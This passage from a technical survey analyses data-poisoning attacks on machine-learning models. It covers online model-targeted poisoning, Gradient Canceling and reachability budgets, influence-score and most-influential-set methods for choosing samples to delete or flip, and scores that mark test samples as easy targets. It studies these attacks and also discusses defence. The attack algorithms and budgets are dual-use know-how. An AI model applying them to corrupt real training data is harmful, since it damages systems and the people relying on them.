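The KKT attack requires the attacker to fix the number of poisoned samples in advance, and more samples do not reliably bring the model closer to the target. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, add samples one at a time instead:

1. Train a model $\theta_t$ on the clean data and the poisoned samples found so far.
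2. Find the sample $(x, y)$ with the largest value of $\ell(x, y; \theta_t) - \ell(x, y; \theta_{\mathrm{tar}})$.
3. Add it to the poisoned samples and repeat.

Step 2 picks a sample that the target fits much better than the current model does, so fitting this sample makes the current model behave more like the target. The largest difference also measures how far the attack still has to go. Suya and colleagues define the loss-based distance from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ as

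$$\max_{x, y} \; \ell(x, y; \theta_1) - \ell(x, y; \theta_2).$$

This distance compares the models' behaviour rather than their parameters. It is asymmetric and covers all possible inputs, including ones absent from the test data.

Their theorem bounds the distance from the poisoned model to the target after $T$ poisoned samples by

$$\frac{\alpha(T) + L(\theta_{\mathrm{tar}}; D) - L(\theta_c; D)}{\gamma T}.$$

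$L$ is the total loss on the clean data, and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the target and the task. The term $\alpha(T)$ is known in online learning theory as regret, the extra loss from choosing each model before seeing the next sample, compared with the best single model in hindsight. For a convex loss with bounded slope and a strongly convex penalty on the weights, $\alpha(T)$ grows no faster than $\log T$. The bound then shrinks like $\log T / T$, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples reduces it by a factor of about 7.5. The theorem covers only targets that some training set could produce.

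The numerator explains why a target with a low loss on the clean data is easier to reach. The same idea gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned samples. Without a penalty on large weights, reaching the target exactly takes at least

$$\frac{L(\theta_{\mathrm{tar}}; D) - L(\theta; D)}{\max_{x, y} \; \ell(x, y; \theta) - \ell(x, y; \theta_{\mathrm{tar}})}$$

samples, for any rival model $\theta$ that fits the clean data better than the target does. If a rival's total loss on the clean data is 120 lower, and no single poisoned sample can favour the target by more than 2, the attacker needs at least 60 samples. With fewer, training would prefer the rival.

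Suya and colleagues compared their attack with the KKT attack on linear models. In the first two rows of the table, the attacker wanted the model to misclassify a group of low-income people in census data. The other rows show overall test accuracy in indiscriminate attacks. The lower bound is the smallest number of samples that could have produced the model their attack reached. They could compute it only for support vector machines (SVMs).

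| Task | Model | Poisoned samples | Lower bound | Accuracy after KKT attack | Accuracy after online attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income group | SVM | 1,866 | 1,667 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| Income group | Logistic regression | 2,005 | – | 24.3% | 0.4% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | SVM | 6,192 | 4,904 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Logistic regression | 3,907 | – | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Dogs and fish | SVM | 169 | 83 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
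| Dogs and fish | Logistic regression | 181 | – | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The online attack was much stronger than the KKT attack against logistic regression, where the KKT attack's optimisation problem is far from convex. Against SVMs, the two attacks lowered overall accuracy about equally. For the income group, the lower bound shows that the online attack used at most about 12% more samples than necessary. For dogs and fish, it may have used twice as many as necessary.

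The indiscriminate attacks needed a lot of poisoned data. The 6,192 poisoned digits are nearly half as many as the 13,007 clean ones. This run also shows that an attack can get closer to its target before accuracy falls much. Suya and colleagues report that their attack steadily approached its targets, but the SVM was still 97.3% accurate after 60% of the poisoned digits had been added, and most of the drop in accuracy came from the remaining 40%.

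### Gradient Canceling

Gradient Canceling extends the KKT attack to neural networks. Let $\kappa$ be the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones, and let $g_c$ and $g_p$ be the average gradients of the training loss over the clean and poisoned samples, both at the target. The attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{2} \|g_c + \kappa \, g_p\|^2.$$

The attacker computes $g_c$ once, starts from a random selection of clean samples and adjusts their features by gradient descent. The model stays fixed at the target parameters throughout, so the attacker retrains only to test the result.

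Gradient matching usually aligns only the directions of two gradients, while Gradient Canceling also matches their sizes. In the threshold example, a new class 0 point anywhere below 0.4 gives a gradient in the right direction, but only a point at $-1.4$ cancels the clean gradient.

Lu and colleagues created targets with the gradient-based method from the table above, which corrupts a trained model's parameters directly. They then retrained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the target and the retrained models lost.

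| Model and dataset | Target | Gradient Canceling, $\kappa = 0.03$ | $\kappa = 0.1$ | $\kappa = 1$ | TGDA, $\kappa = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 |
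| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 |

Gradient Canceling beat TGDA by a wide margin on every model, though much of the advantage probably comes from the targets. When Lu and colleagues instead used models that TGDA had produced with $\kappa = 1$ as targets, Gradient Canceling with $\kappa = 0.03$ lowered accuracy by only 2.66 points for logistic regression and 0.98 for the convolutional network. These drops were slightly smaller than those TGDA caused with the same budget.

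The results also depend on how far the attacker may move the features. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned digits to the range of the clean data, the drop in accuracy at $\kappa = 0.03$ shrank from about 23 to 11 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network. This supports Engstrom and colleagues, who attributed Gradient Canceling's weak result on CIFAR-10 to a rule that poisoned images must have valid pixel values. Their metagradient attack outperformed it under that rule. But clipping removed only about half of the attack's effect on digits, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

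### Which parameters poisoning can reach

Lu and colleagues call a target reachable with budget $\kappa$ if some permitted set of poisoned samples makes $g_c + \kappa \, g_p = 0$. For two-class logistic regression, they derive the smallest budget that makes a target reachable.

Take the inner product of this equation with the target weights $w$:

$$w \cdot g_c + \kappa \, (w \cdot g_p) = 0.$$

The inner product of $w$ with a gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as all the weights grow in proportion. For a single sample with margin $m$, it equals

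$$-\frac{m}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

A target with many wrong predictions usually makes $w \cdot g_c$ positive, because larger weights make wrong predictions more costly. The poisoned samples have to offset this with a negative value. But the expression above never falls below about $-0.278$, which it reaches at $m \approx 1.28$. At smaller positive margins the sample has little leverage, and at larger ones the model already fits it well. The average over any set of poisoned samples cannot fall below $-0.278$ either, so the attacker needs

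$$\kappa \ge \tau = \max\left(\frac{w \cdot g_c}{0.278},\, 0\right).$$

If the features are unrestricted, this budget is also sufficient, because the attacker can place the poisoned samples along the direction of $g_c$ so that every component cancels.

Suppose there is one feature, and every clean sample has $x = 1$ with label $+1$ or $x = -1$ with label $-1$. The target $w = -1$ misclassifies every sample with a margin of $-1$. Then $w \cdot g_c = 0.731$ and $\tau = 2.6$, so the attacker needs 2.6 poisoned samples for each clean one. The target $w = -0.1$ makes the same predictions, but its threshold is only $\tau = 0.19$.

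With the smaller budget, the poisoned samples still need a margin of about 1.28, so their features have to be about 12.8 in size instead of 1.28. An attacker can shrink any poor linear classifier further in this way, and its threshold tends to zero. If the features are unrestricted, there is therefore no minimum budget for lowering the accuracy of logistic regression, only for reaching particular weights. If the features have to stay within a fixed range, a budget of $\tau$ is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

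Lu and colleagues observed the same effect on digits. Halving the target's weights lowered the threshold for logistic regression from 1.15 to 0.54 and raised the accuracy loss at $\kappa = 0.03$ from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

One experiment tested the threshold $\tau$ on a two-dimensional dataset that logistic regression classifies perfectly, with 200 samples clustered around four points. The target weights came from a grid, and all of them misclassify every sample. Gradient Canceling lowered the accuracy from 100% to 0% when the budget was at least $\tau$, but failed to do so with smaller budgets.

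In least-squares regression, by contrast, if the features and labels are unrestricted, a single sample can contribute an arbitrarily large gradient, so any budget above zero is enough. The threshold example also uses squared distances, which is why one added point at $-1.4$ could produce the desired mean. If points had to lie between 0 and 8, each new class 0 point could contribute a gradient of at most 0.4, and it would take five of them to cancel the gradient of $-1.8$.

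For neural networks, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the gradients in the earlier layers must also cancel. For the models in the table above, Lu and colleagues report thresholds from 0.98 to 2.48, computed with the two-class formula, which they found more indicative. The bound they prove for ten classes is about four times smaller, so a budget between the two values might still be enough. In their experiments, the gradient did not shrink to zero with budgets below the reported threshold, but this could also mean that gradient descent failed to find a solution. With budgets equal to the threshold, the retrained models came close to their targets. ResNet-18, for example, lost 19.98 points of accuracy, compared with 21.69 for its target.

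### When the target is the wrong goal

The attacker first has to find good target parameters. Lu and colleagues prepare a series of increasingly corrupted models and discard those whose threshold exceeds the budget. They run Gradient Canceling on the rest, keep the targets it nearly reaches, and pick the one with the largest drop in validation accuracy. Koh and colleagues likewise try many decoy parameters and keep those that give the highest test loss. Using target parameters makes the search for poisoned data smooth, but the attacker still has to compare separate candidates by the damage they do.

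Getting close to the target weights does not guarantee damage either. Suppose the clean weights are $(1, 0)$, the target is $(-0.1, 0)$, and the attacker's budget allows only $(0.05, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$. The weights $(0.05, 0)$ are much closer to the target but leave every prediction unchanged, while $(-1, 0)$ reverses every prediction.

An attacker can also succeed without reaching her target. In the version of the threshold example where points must lie between 0 and 8, reaching the target takes five new points, but three new class 0 points at 0 move the threshold to 3.75, which causes the same error. Koh and colleagues found that aiming for an ambitious but unreachable decoy sometimes worked better than exactly reaching a modest one. In the Gradient Canceling experiments, ResNet-18 lost 13.73 percentage points of accuracy with $\kappa = 0.03$, although the reported threshold for reaching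 its target was 1.29.

For neural networks, even a zero gradient at the target does not mean that training will arrive there. The model from the previous section that predicts $a \cdot b \cdot x$ has zero gradient at $a = b = 0$ for any training data. If these parameters were the target, Gradient Canceling's objective would already be zero before any poisoned samples were added. But the point is usually a saddle, and training from a random start moves away from it. Lu and colleagues mention that the definition of reachability could include conditions on curvature or stability. They test more directly whether training reaches the target by retraining models, though with the same random seed for every attack.

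*Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) presents reachability as a way to quantify the fundamental limits of data poisoning, but it does so for one set of target parameters at a time. TGDA and the metagradient attack have no preset target, so being unable to reach one particular model does not limit the damage they can do. Using reachability to limit lost accuracy would require ruling out every model with low enough accuracy, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may not be computationally feasible.

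## Scoring samples one at a time

An attacker who can delete or relabel a few training samples has to choose which ones. The method that takes the least computation is to score each sample by how much it affects the model, then alter the samples with the highest scores. With 40,000 training images and a limit of 1,000 edits, the attacker computes and sorts 40,000 scores instead of searching through all possible sets of 1,000. This works well if each sample affects the model independently of the others, but it can fail completely if not.

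### Leave-one-out and influence scores

Let $F(D)$ be the attacker's objective after training on $D$. The leave-one-out score of sample $i$ is the change in the objective when the training set omits that sample:

$$s_i = F(D \setminus \{i\}) - F(D).$$

$F$ can be anything the attacker can measure, including the number of test errors. In the threshold example, with training points at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, deleting the point at 2 or the point at 8 moves the threshold from 4 to 3.75, so the classifier misclassifies the test point at 3.8. These two training points score 1 and the other four score 0.

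Leave-one-out scores take one training run per sample, and for a neural network the random variation between runs would hide most of them. Influence scores need only one trained model. Suppose that every sample has a weight of 1 in the training loss, so that deleting a sample lowers its weight to 0. The influence score is the rate at which a smooth objective, such as the validation loss $V$, changes as the weight starts to fall, extended in a straight line to a weight of 0. Implicit differentiation, applied to these weights instead of pixel values, gives

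$$I_i = \nabla V(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss. A positive score means that deleting the sample should raise the validation loss. The attacker computes $H^{-1} \nabla V$ once, after which each score takes only one inner product.

The linear approximation can be inaccurate even for a single deletion. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares influence scores with exact deletion effects in linear regression. The exact effect on a prediction is the influence score divided by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is the sample's leverage. Leverage is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's prediction for a sample depends on that sample's own label. For example, deleting a sample with an influence score of 2 and a leverage of 0.1 changes the prediction by about 2.2, while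 deleting one with a score of 1 and a leverage of 0.9 changes it by 10. The influence scores therefore rank these two samples in the wrong order.

The same correction applies to the class means in the threshold example. Each of the three class 0 points has a leverage of 1/3, so deleting one has 1.5 times the estimated effect.

If an objective has zero gradient at the trained model, every influence score is zero. Hu and colleagues give the training loss and the squared distance from the original parameters as examples.

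### Gradient norms, margins and label flips

The gradient norm of a sample, $\|\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)\|$, takes even less computation, because it requires neither the Hessian nor any validation samples. It measures how strongly a sample pulls on the parameters, but not in which direction. The training points at 0 and 2 are equally far from their class mean, so they have the same gradient norm. Deleting the point at 2 causes a test error, but deleting the point at 0 moves the threshold to 4.25, which leaves all six predictions correct.

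Margin scores rank training samples by their distance from the decision boundary, on the theory that the closest samples determine its position. This is true of a support vector machine but not of the threshold classifier. The points at 2 and 6 are closest to the threshold classifier's boundary, yet deleting the point at 6 causes no error, while deleting the point at 8, one of the two furthest away, does.

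A label flip is the same as deleting a sample and adding it back with another label $y_i'$. Its influence score is therefore a difference between two gradients:

$$\nabla V(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \big[ \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) - \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i, y_i'; \theta) \big].$$

For a flip of the training point at 2, the same linear estimate puts the threshold at 3.0, and retraining puts it at 3.125. The estimate's two errors partly cancel, because it understates the shift from the deletion (0.17 instead of 0.25) and overstates the shift from the addition (0.83 instead of 0.63).

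### When the scores do not add up

An attacker who picks the $k$ highest-scoring samples relies on the premise that the effect of a set is roughly the sum of its members' effects:

$$F(D \setminus S) - F(D) \approx \sum_{i \in S} s_i.$$

If this held exactly, the $k$ highest scores would always give the best set of size $k$.

The premise can fail badly for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test point the label of the closest training point. Suppose the training set has two class A points at −0.1 and 0.1 and a class B point at 1, and the test point is at 0. The classifier predicts A. If the attacker deletes only one A point, the other is still 0.1 away and the prediction does not change, so each A point scores zero. If she deletes both, the prediction becomes B, even though their scores add up to zero.

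A smoother objective would not help. For example, the attacker could measure how much further the test point is from the nearest B point than from the nearest A point, but this difference is 0.9 with both A points or with either one. The scores are zero because each A point can replace the other, not because the error count is flat.

The sum can also be too large. In the threshold example, the training points at 2 and 8 each have a leave-one-out score of 1, so the sum predicts two errors. Deleting both moves the threshold to 3.5, but the classifier still gets only the test point at 3.8 wrong. Each deletion causes the same error, so the sum counts it twice.

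Interactions occur in ordinary regression too. Suppose a regression line must pass through the origin, and the training samples $(x, y)$ are (1, 4), (2, 1), a second copy of (2, 1), and (1, −8). The least-squares slope is 0. An attacker wants the slope as low as possible and can delete two samples.

| Deleted samples | Sum of influence scores | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | −0.40 | −0.44 |
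| one copy of (2, 1) | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| (1, 4) and one copy of (2, 1) | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| both copies of (2, 1) | −0.40 | −2.00 |

Selecting two samples by either influence or leave-one-out scores means deleting (1, 4) and one copy of (2, 1). Deleting both copies of (2, 1) instead lowers the slope much further. Either copy alone keeps the fitted line near its original position, but with both gone, the sample at (1, −8) pulls the line down sharply.

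Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They prove that deleting $c$ copies of a sample with leverage $h$ has

$$\frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - c\,h}$$

times the effect of deleting one copy. Here $c = 2$ and $h = 0.4$, so the factor is 6 and not 2. It grows without limit as $c\,h$ approaches 1, and Hu and colleagues expect clusters of similar samples to behave in much the same way.

They also describe the opposite case, cancellation, in which deleting a second sample undoes part of the effect of deleting the first, even though each deletion alone would help the attacker. Either problem can make the top-scoring samples the wrong set to delete, even when every leave-one-out score is exact.

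### Rescoring after each deletion

Greedy rescoring, which Kuschnig and colleagues proposed for linear regression in 2021, accounts for some of these interactions. The attacker deletes the highest-scoring sample, retrains the model, rescores the remaining samples and repeats. In the threshold example, the point at 8 scores zero after she deletes the point at 2, so she no longer counts the same error twice.

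Hu and colleagues compared greedy rescoring with choosing the whole set from one round of scores. They used linear regression for concrete strength, logistic regression for simulated waveforms, and a two-layer neural network for handwritten digits. Their objective was the change in the model's output on individual test samples. Rescoring found sets with a larger average effect in all three tasks and at every set size they tried.

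The improvement takes a lot of computation. For the neural network, Hu and colleagues averaged over five models to reduce the effect of randomness. Choosing $k$ samples would have taken $5k$ training runs, so they used an approximation instead.

Greedy rescoring also cannot correct a bad first choice. In the regression example, it first deletes (1, 4), which has the highest individual score. The best second deletion is then one of the copies, for a total change of −1.20 instead of −2.00. In the nearest-neighbour example, all three training points initially score zero. If the attacker happens to delete an A point first, rescoring shows that the other A point now matters. But if she deletes the B point first, she can no longer get the prediction B.

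Hu and colleagues prove that rescoring finds the best pair in one regression setting with cancellation, provided that the pair includes the single most influential sample. A more general guarantee would require diminishing returns, meaning that a deletion never has a larger effect after other deletions than before them. Greedy selection would then achieve at least 63% of the best possible effect. The regression example violates this condition, because deleting the first copy of (2, 1) lowers the slope by 0.33 and deleting the second lowers it by another 1.67. Hu and colleagues show that a second-order approximation of the deletion effect also generally violates the condition, and conclude that even approximate solutions are probably hard to find.

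### Finding the most influential set exactly

For one kind of problem, an exact solution is easy to compute. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, consider a regression with a single coefficient of interest. If $r_i$ is the residual of sample $i$, the vertical distance from the line to the sample, then deleting a set $S$ lowers the slope by exactly

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}.$$

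The numerator and denominator are both simple sums over the samples, but their ratio is not, which is why the samples interact. The algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible ratio, gives each sample the score $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, and picks the $k$ samples with the highest scores. It then computes the ratio for this set, uses it as the next $\eta$, and repeats until the set stops changing.

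In the regression example, with $\eta = 0$, the algorithm picks (1, 4) and one copy of (2, 1), which gives a ratio of 1.2. With $\eta = 1.2$, the sample (1, 4) scores 5.2 and each copy of (2, 1) scores 6.8, so the algorithm picks the two copies, which gives a ratio of 2. With $\eta = 2$, it picks the same two copies and stops. Individual scores can therefore identify the best set, but only if they include a number that depends on the whole set.

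Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the algorithm always finds the best set of the chosen size. In small simulations, it agreed with exhaustive search every time, while greedy rescoring sometimes did not. Choosing 100,000 of a million samples took less than 0.2 seconds.

They then applied it to seven randomised trials of microcredit, small loans to poor households. Broderick, Giordano and Meager had studied the same trials with a well-known method that adds up influence scores. Deleting a single observation reverses the sign of the estimated average effect in two trials, and deleting 15 is enough in all seven, although the smallest trial has 961 observations. Greedy rescoring often came close to the largest possible effect but chose different observations from those in the best set. In a trial from Mongolia, it made one early choice that it could not undo, and the gap between its effect and that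 of the best set kept growing.

The algorithm does not extend to most poisoning problems, because it requires an objective with this ratio form. Classification losses and neural networks do not have it.

### How well the sums predict real deletions

The examples so far use data designed to make the sums fail. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the sums on real data by deleting groups of samples and retraining. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 samples, for tasks such as filtering spam and predicting hospital readmissions. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training samples. To make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, they grouped samples that were similar, for example in a feature, their gradients or their influence on the same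 test sample.

The sums ranked the groups surprisingly well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects, although the predictions were often much too small. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.86 for naturally occurring groups, each made up of the sentences one crowdworker had written for a language task.

An attacker who only wants to know which group matters most may not need accurate estimates of how large each group's effect is. But some of the correlation between predicted and actual effects may reflect the hundredfold range in group size, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. The attacker also looks for the most damaging set of a fixed size, and for that search a few badly ranked sets matter more than the average accuracy across sets.

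Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to the Hessian. Influence scores use the Hessian of the full training set, but deleting a group changes the curvature of the loss. When they recalculated the Hessian without the deleted samples, the estimates were close to the actual effects in most of their tests. In the regression example, deleting both copies of (2, 1) lowers the curvature from 10 to 2, and using the new value gives the exact answer. However, each group then has its own Hessian, so the attacker can no longer score samples one at a time.

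The high correlations hold for these datasets but not in general. Koh and colleagues built artificial data on which the predicted and actual effects of some groups have opposite signs. They also point out that the bias reverses when an attacker adds samples, as in the label flip above, so the sum tends to overstate the damage.

These experiments used models with convex losses. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports much worse results for deep networks. The scores were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their quality also depended on the penalty on large weights, the approximations used to compute the scores and the choice of test sample. The cause is less clear. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023)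 re-examined the earlier experiments and the procedures researchers use to check influence scores.

### Exact influence scores for neural networks

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, removes one source of error by using metagradients to compute influence scores without a Hessian. On CIFAR-10, it reached a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining, compared with only 0.25 for the best earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom also tested it on Gemma-2B, a small language model, by deleting random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune the model to follow instructions. MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than random guessing.

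One backward pass through training gives the scores of all training samples, but only for a single objective. This is enough for an indiscriminate attack, because the average validation loss is one number. Tracing 1,000 predictions separately takes 1,000 passes. Chen and colleagues use fewer passes. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can give the scores for any weighted combination of test losses, and they estimate the scores for every prediction from a limited number of such combinations. In their experiments, this worked better than existing alternatives with the same number of passes.

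Exact influence scores are still derivatives, and each prediction is still a sum of them. The scores in the regression example are exact too, but they select the wrong pair. The published tests delete samples at random, so they provide little evidence about this problem. If a test deletes a random 1% of the training set, any particular pair of samples is deleted together only about once in 10,000 trials.

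Hu and colleagues raise a related objection to the linear datamodeling score, the standard measure of accuracy in this field. This measure is the rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual outcomes for random subsets of the training data. A method may therefore do well on it because it attributes predictions better or because it fits the assumption of additivity.

Repeated metagradient steps can partly correct for interactions, because each step recomputes the scores after the training weights have changed. Engstrom and colleagues used this approach to select instruction data for Gemma-2B. The resulting model outperformed models trained on the full dataset or on data selected by other methods. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to imitation learning, where a model learns a task by copying demonstrations. It uses MAGIC to estimate how changing each demonstration's weight would affect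 performance.

Both projects use the scores to improve a model. An attacker could reverse the sign and look for edits that harm it, but we can't infer how much damage she could do from how well the scores select helpful data. Removing a few bad samples from a large pool is also a different task from altering a few samples in a good dataset, where the remaining samples may make up for the change.

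### Which test samples are easy to poison

Test samples can have scores as well. In targeted attacks, some of them are much easier to poison than others.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the differences using gradient matching, which aligns the gradients of the poisoned images with the gradient the attacker wants. They tried to make the model misclassify each of the first 100 aeroplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. They repeated every attack eight times with new starting weights. The attacker could slightly alter 1% of the training images without changing their labels.

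The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to it. Of the 900 attacks, 528 (58.67%) succeeded in all eight attempts, and 157 (17.44%) succeeded in less than 40% of them, meaning at most three.

Xu and colleagues propose scores that predict these differences without running an attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) measures how consistently a model gets a test sample right during ordinary training on clean data. If $f_{m,n}$ is the model after epoch $n$ of training run $m$, then for a test sample $x_t$ with true label $y_t$,

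$$\mathrm{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t\big].$$

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 training runs of 40 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 4,000 predictions per test sample. The idea is that a sample whose predicted label keeps changing lies near a decision boundary, where a small push can move it across.

In each of the ten classes, they then attacked the 50 test samples with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, trying every wrong label eight times, for a total of 72,000 attacks. For aeroplanes, the success rate was 47.28% at high EPA and 93.83% at low EPA. The success rate was 22.22% for one picture of a car, which the clean models misclassified only about five times in 4,000. It was 98.61% for another, which they classified correctly only about 110 times in 4,000.

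Part of this contrast may not be due to poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of test sample and wrong label, a clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations when they tested their more detailed scores. A transfer-learning experiment, in which the victim trains only the last layer of an existing network, gives clearer evidence. It used only test samples that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. The Bullseye attack succeeded on 94.7% of the low-EPA samples and 49.8% of the high-EPA samples.

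The model's confidence after training is a poor substitute for EPA. In one comparison, the trained model was more than 99.9% confident in the correct label for samples with lower EPA, slightly more than for high-EPA samples. Yet attacks on the lower-EPA samples succeeded about twice as often (90.5% compared with 46.8%).

### Poisoning distance and the budget lower bound

EPA gives each test sample one score, but an attack's success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues therefore add two scores for each pair of sample and label.

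The poisoning distance $\delta$ is the size of the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model $\theta_c$ give the test sample the attacker's label $y_p$:

$$\delta = \min\big\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, \theta_c - \eta\, g) = y_p\big\}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \ell(x_t, y_p; \theta_c).$$

In the threshold example, let the probability of class 1 be $\sigma(x - t)$. For the test point at 3.8, the gradient of the cross-entropy for the wrong label is 0.55 and the threshold has to fall by 0.2, so $\delta = 0.2/0.55 = 0.36$. For the test point at 3, the gradient is 0.73 and the threshold has to fall by 1, so $\delta = 1.37$. Here $\delta$ correctly ranks the nearer point as easier to flip, since the attacker has to move the training point at 2 by more than 1.2 to flip it and by more than 6 to flip the other.

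The budget lower bound $\tau$ uses the same altered model, $\theta_c - \delta g$. It is the smallest share of poisoned data that could make training stop at those parameters, calculated with the multiclass version of Lu and colleagues' reachability threshold. Since that threshold covers only one set of parameters, $\tau$ only roughly indicates how much data an attack needs.

For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that was hardest for gradient matching to produce with the one that was easiest. On average, $\delta$ was larger for the harder label in eight of the ten classes, and so was $\tau$, though the values for individual samples varied widely. For horses, both scores were lower on average for the harder label. On one graphics card, calculating $\delta$ for all nine wrong labels of a test sample took 1.3 seconds and calculating $\tau$ took about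 30, whereas EPA requires many complete training runs.

### What an average success rate hides

An average attack success rate of 79% could mean that an attack has a 79% chance of succeeding on every test sample, or that it succeeds every time on most samples and almost never on some. An attacker who needs to change one particular prediction may have a chance far below the average. If any of several test samples would do, she can choose an easy one, so the average understates the danger.

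The average also depends on the budget, and this effect differs between samples. Xu and colleagues compared ten high-EPA samples with ten low-EPA samples. Poisoning 5% of the training set changed the predictions for the high-EPA samples 72.5% of the time, while poisoning only 0.1% changed those for the low-EPA samples 70% of the time. In a separate test on pictures of dogs, nearly all attacks succeeded at a budget of 1%, with almost no difference between high and low EPA. At 0.1%, the success rate was 26.3% for high-EPA samples and 66.2% for low-EPA samples.

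Xu and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's success on the samples with the highest EPA. This shows how strong the attack is, since many attacks succeed on easy samples. A defender who wants to know how exposed a system is needs the success rate on the samples with the lowest EPA instead. Xu and colleagues suggest giving these samples extra protection, such as manual inspection, a check on whether several models agree, or a certified defence. They acknowledge that attackers could use the same scores to find easy targets.

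EPA requires the true label of a test sample, which a defender often doesn't know. The dominant prediction score replaces it with the label that the models predict most often. The two scores agree when that label is correct, as it was for 99.55% of the 2,000 CIFAR-10 test samples with the highest dominant prediction scores. When the models consistently make the same mistake on a sample, its low EPA marks it as vulnerable, but its high dominant prediction score marks it as safe.

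The scores also predict attack success better for samples with extreme scores than for those in between. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. For the Bullseye attack, the correlation was −0.511. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, EPA did not predict success reliably. With one of the two wrong labels Xu and colleagues tried, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of attempts against high-EPA samples and 25% against low-EPA samples, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. They suspect that the models had not learned the classes well enough for their predictions during training to be informative. A defender can test the ranking by attacking a few high-scoring and low-scoring samples before relying on it.
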